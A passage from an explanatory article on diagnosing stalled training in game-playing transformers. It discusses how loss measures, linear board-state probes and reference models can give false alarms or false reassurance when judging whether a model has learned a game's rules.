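This language model was not stalled at the time, because its predictions of common phrases were still improving. A change in $\lambda$ also shows only that the model is changing, so a researcher still has to find out how. But when a model's loss is flat, $\lambda$ could reveal changes that probes for the board would miss.

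In the same study, a second transformer learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. In the later stages of training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A game model could likewise become better at ordinary games and less reliable in strange ones, so it makes sense to repeat the tests on unusual games at several checkpoints instead of assuming that the latest is the best.

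Neither approach can predict when a plateau will end. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures explain the sudden improvement in modular addition but don't predict when it will happen. Progress inside a stalled model is a reason to continue training for a while, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss will fall.

### When the checks mislead

The most likely cause of a false alarm, where the tests indicate a problem that the model does not have, is a probe whose labels don't match how the model represents the board. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT, which used black/white/empty labels, would have caused a false alarm, and so would probes for single cells in Sudoku, where the network represents rows, columns and boxes. Testing the probe on a reference model that has clearly learned the rules guards against this. If the probe fails there, its failure on the stalled model means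 little.

A reference may not be enough if the stalled model has found a different solution. The hand-set tic-tac-toe network can record marks either as X and O or by whether they belong to the player who has just moved, and both versions predict perfectly. A researcher should therefore try several labellings before deciding that an ingredient is missing, and should give more weight to the errors from step 2 than to a failed probe. If a model makes no errors of a certain kind on a thorough set of tests, it does not need the ingredient in the form the researcher expected.

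Step 1 can also produce false alarms. Dropout raises the training loss, so a perfect model can appear stuck above the floor. The comparison should use the loss on held-out games with dropout turned off.

The opposite mistake is to be reassured by a readable board that the model's output ignores. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) examined transformers that failed to learn a two-step image task. The network had to recognise two indicators in an image, compare them, and use the result to determine where to look. The study probed the attention heads for this information in a network that stayed stuck and one that suddenly learned the task after a change to the softmax function in its attention layers. It cautions that a network may not use information that a linear probe can read accurately.

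The checkers network trained on random games is a similar case, since it would have looked better than the network trained on human games if judged by probes alone.

A probe can also recover much of the board from information about which moves are legal, so a model that found legal moves without representing the board might still appear to represent it. To check this, a researcher can fit the same kind of probe to the model's output probabilities. If that probe recovers the board nearly as well as one fitted to the middle layers, the probes provide little evidence of a separate internal board, and only the edits in step 4 can show whether the model uses one.
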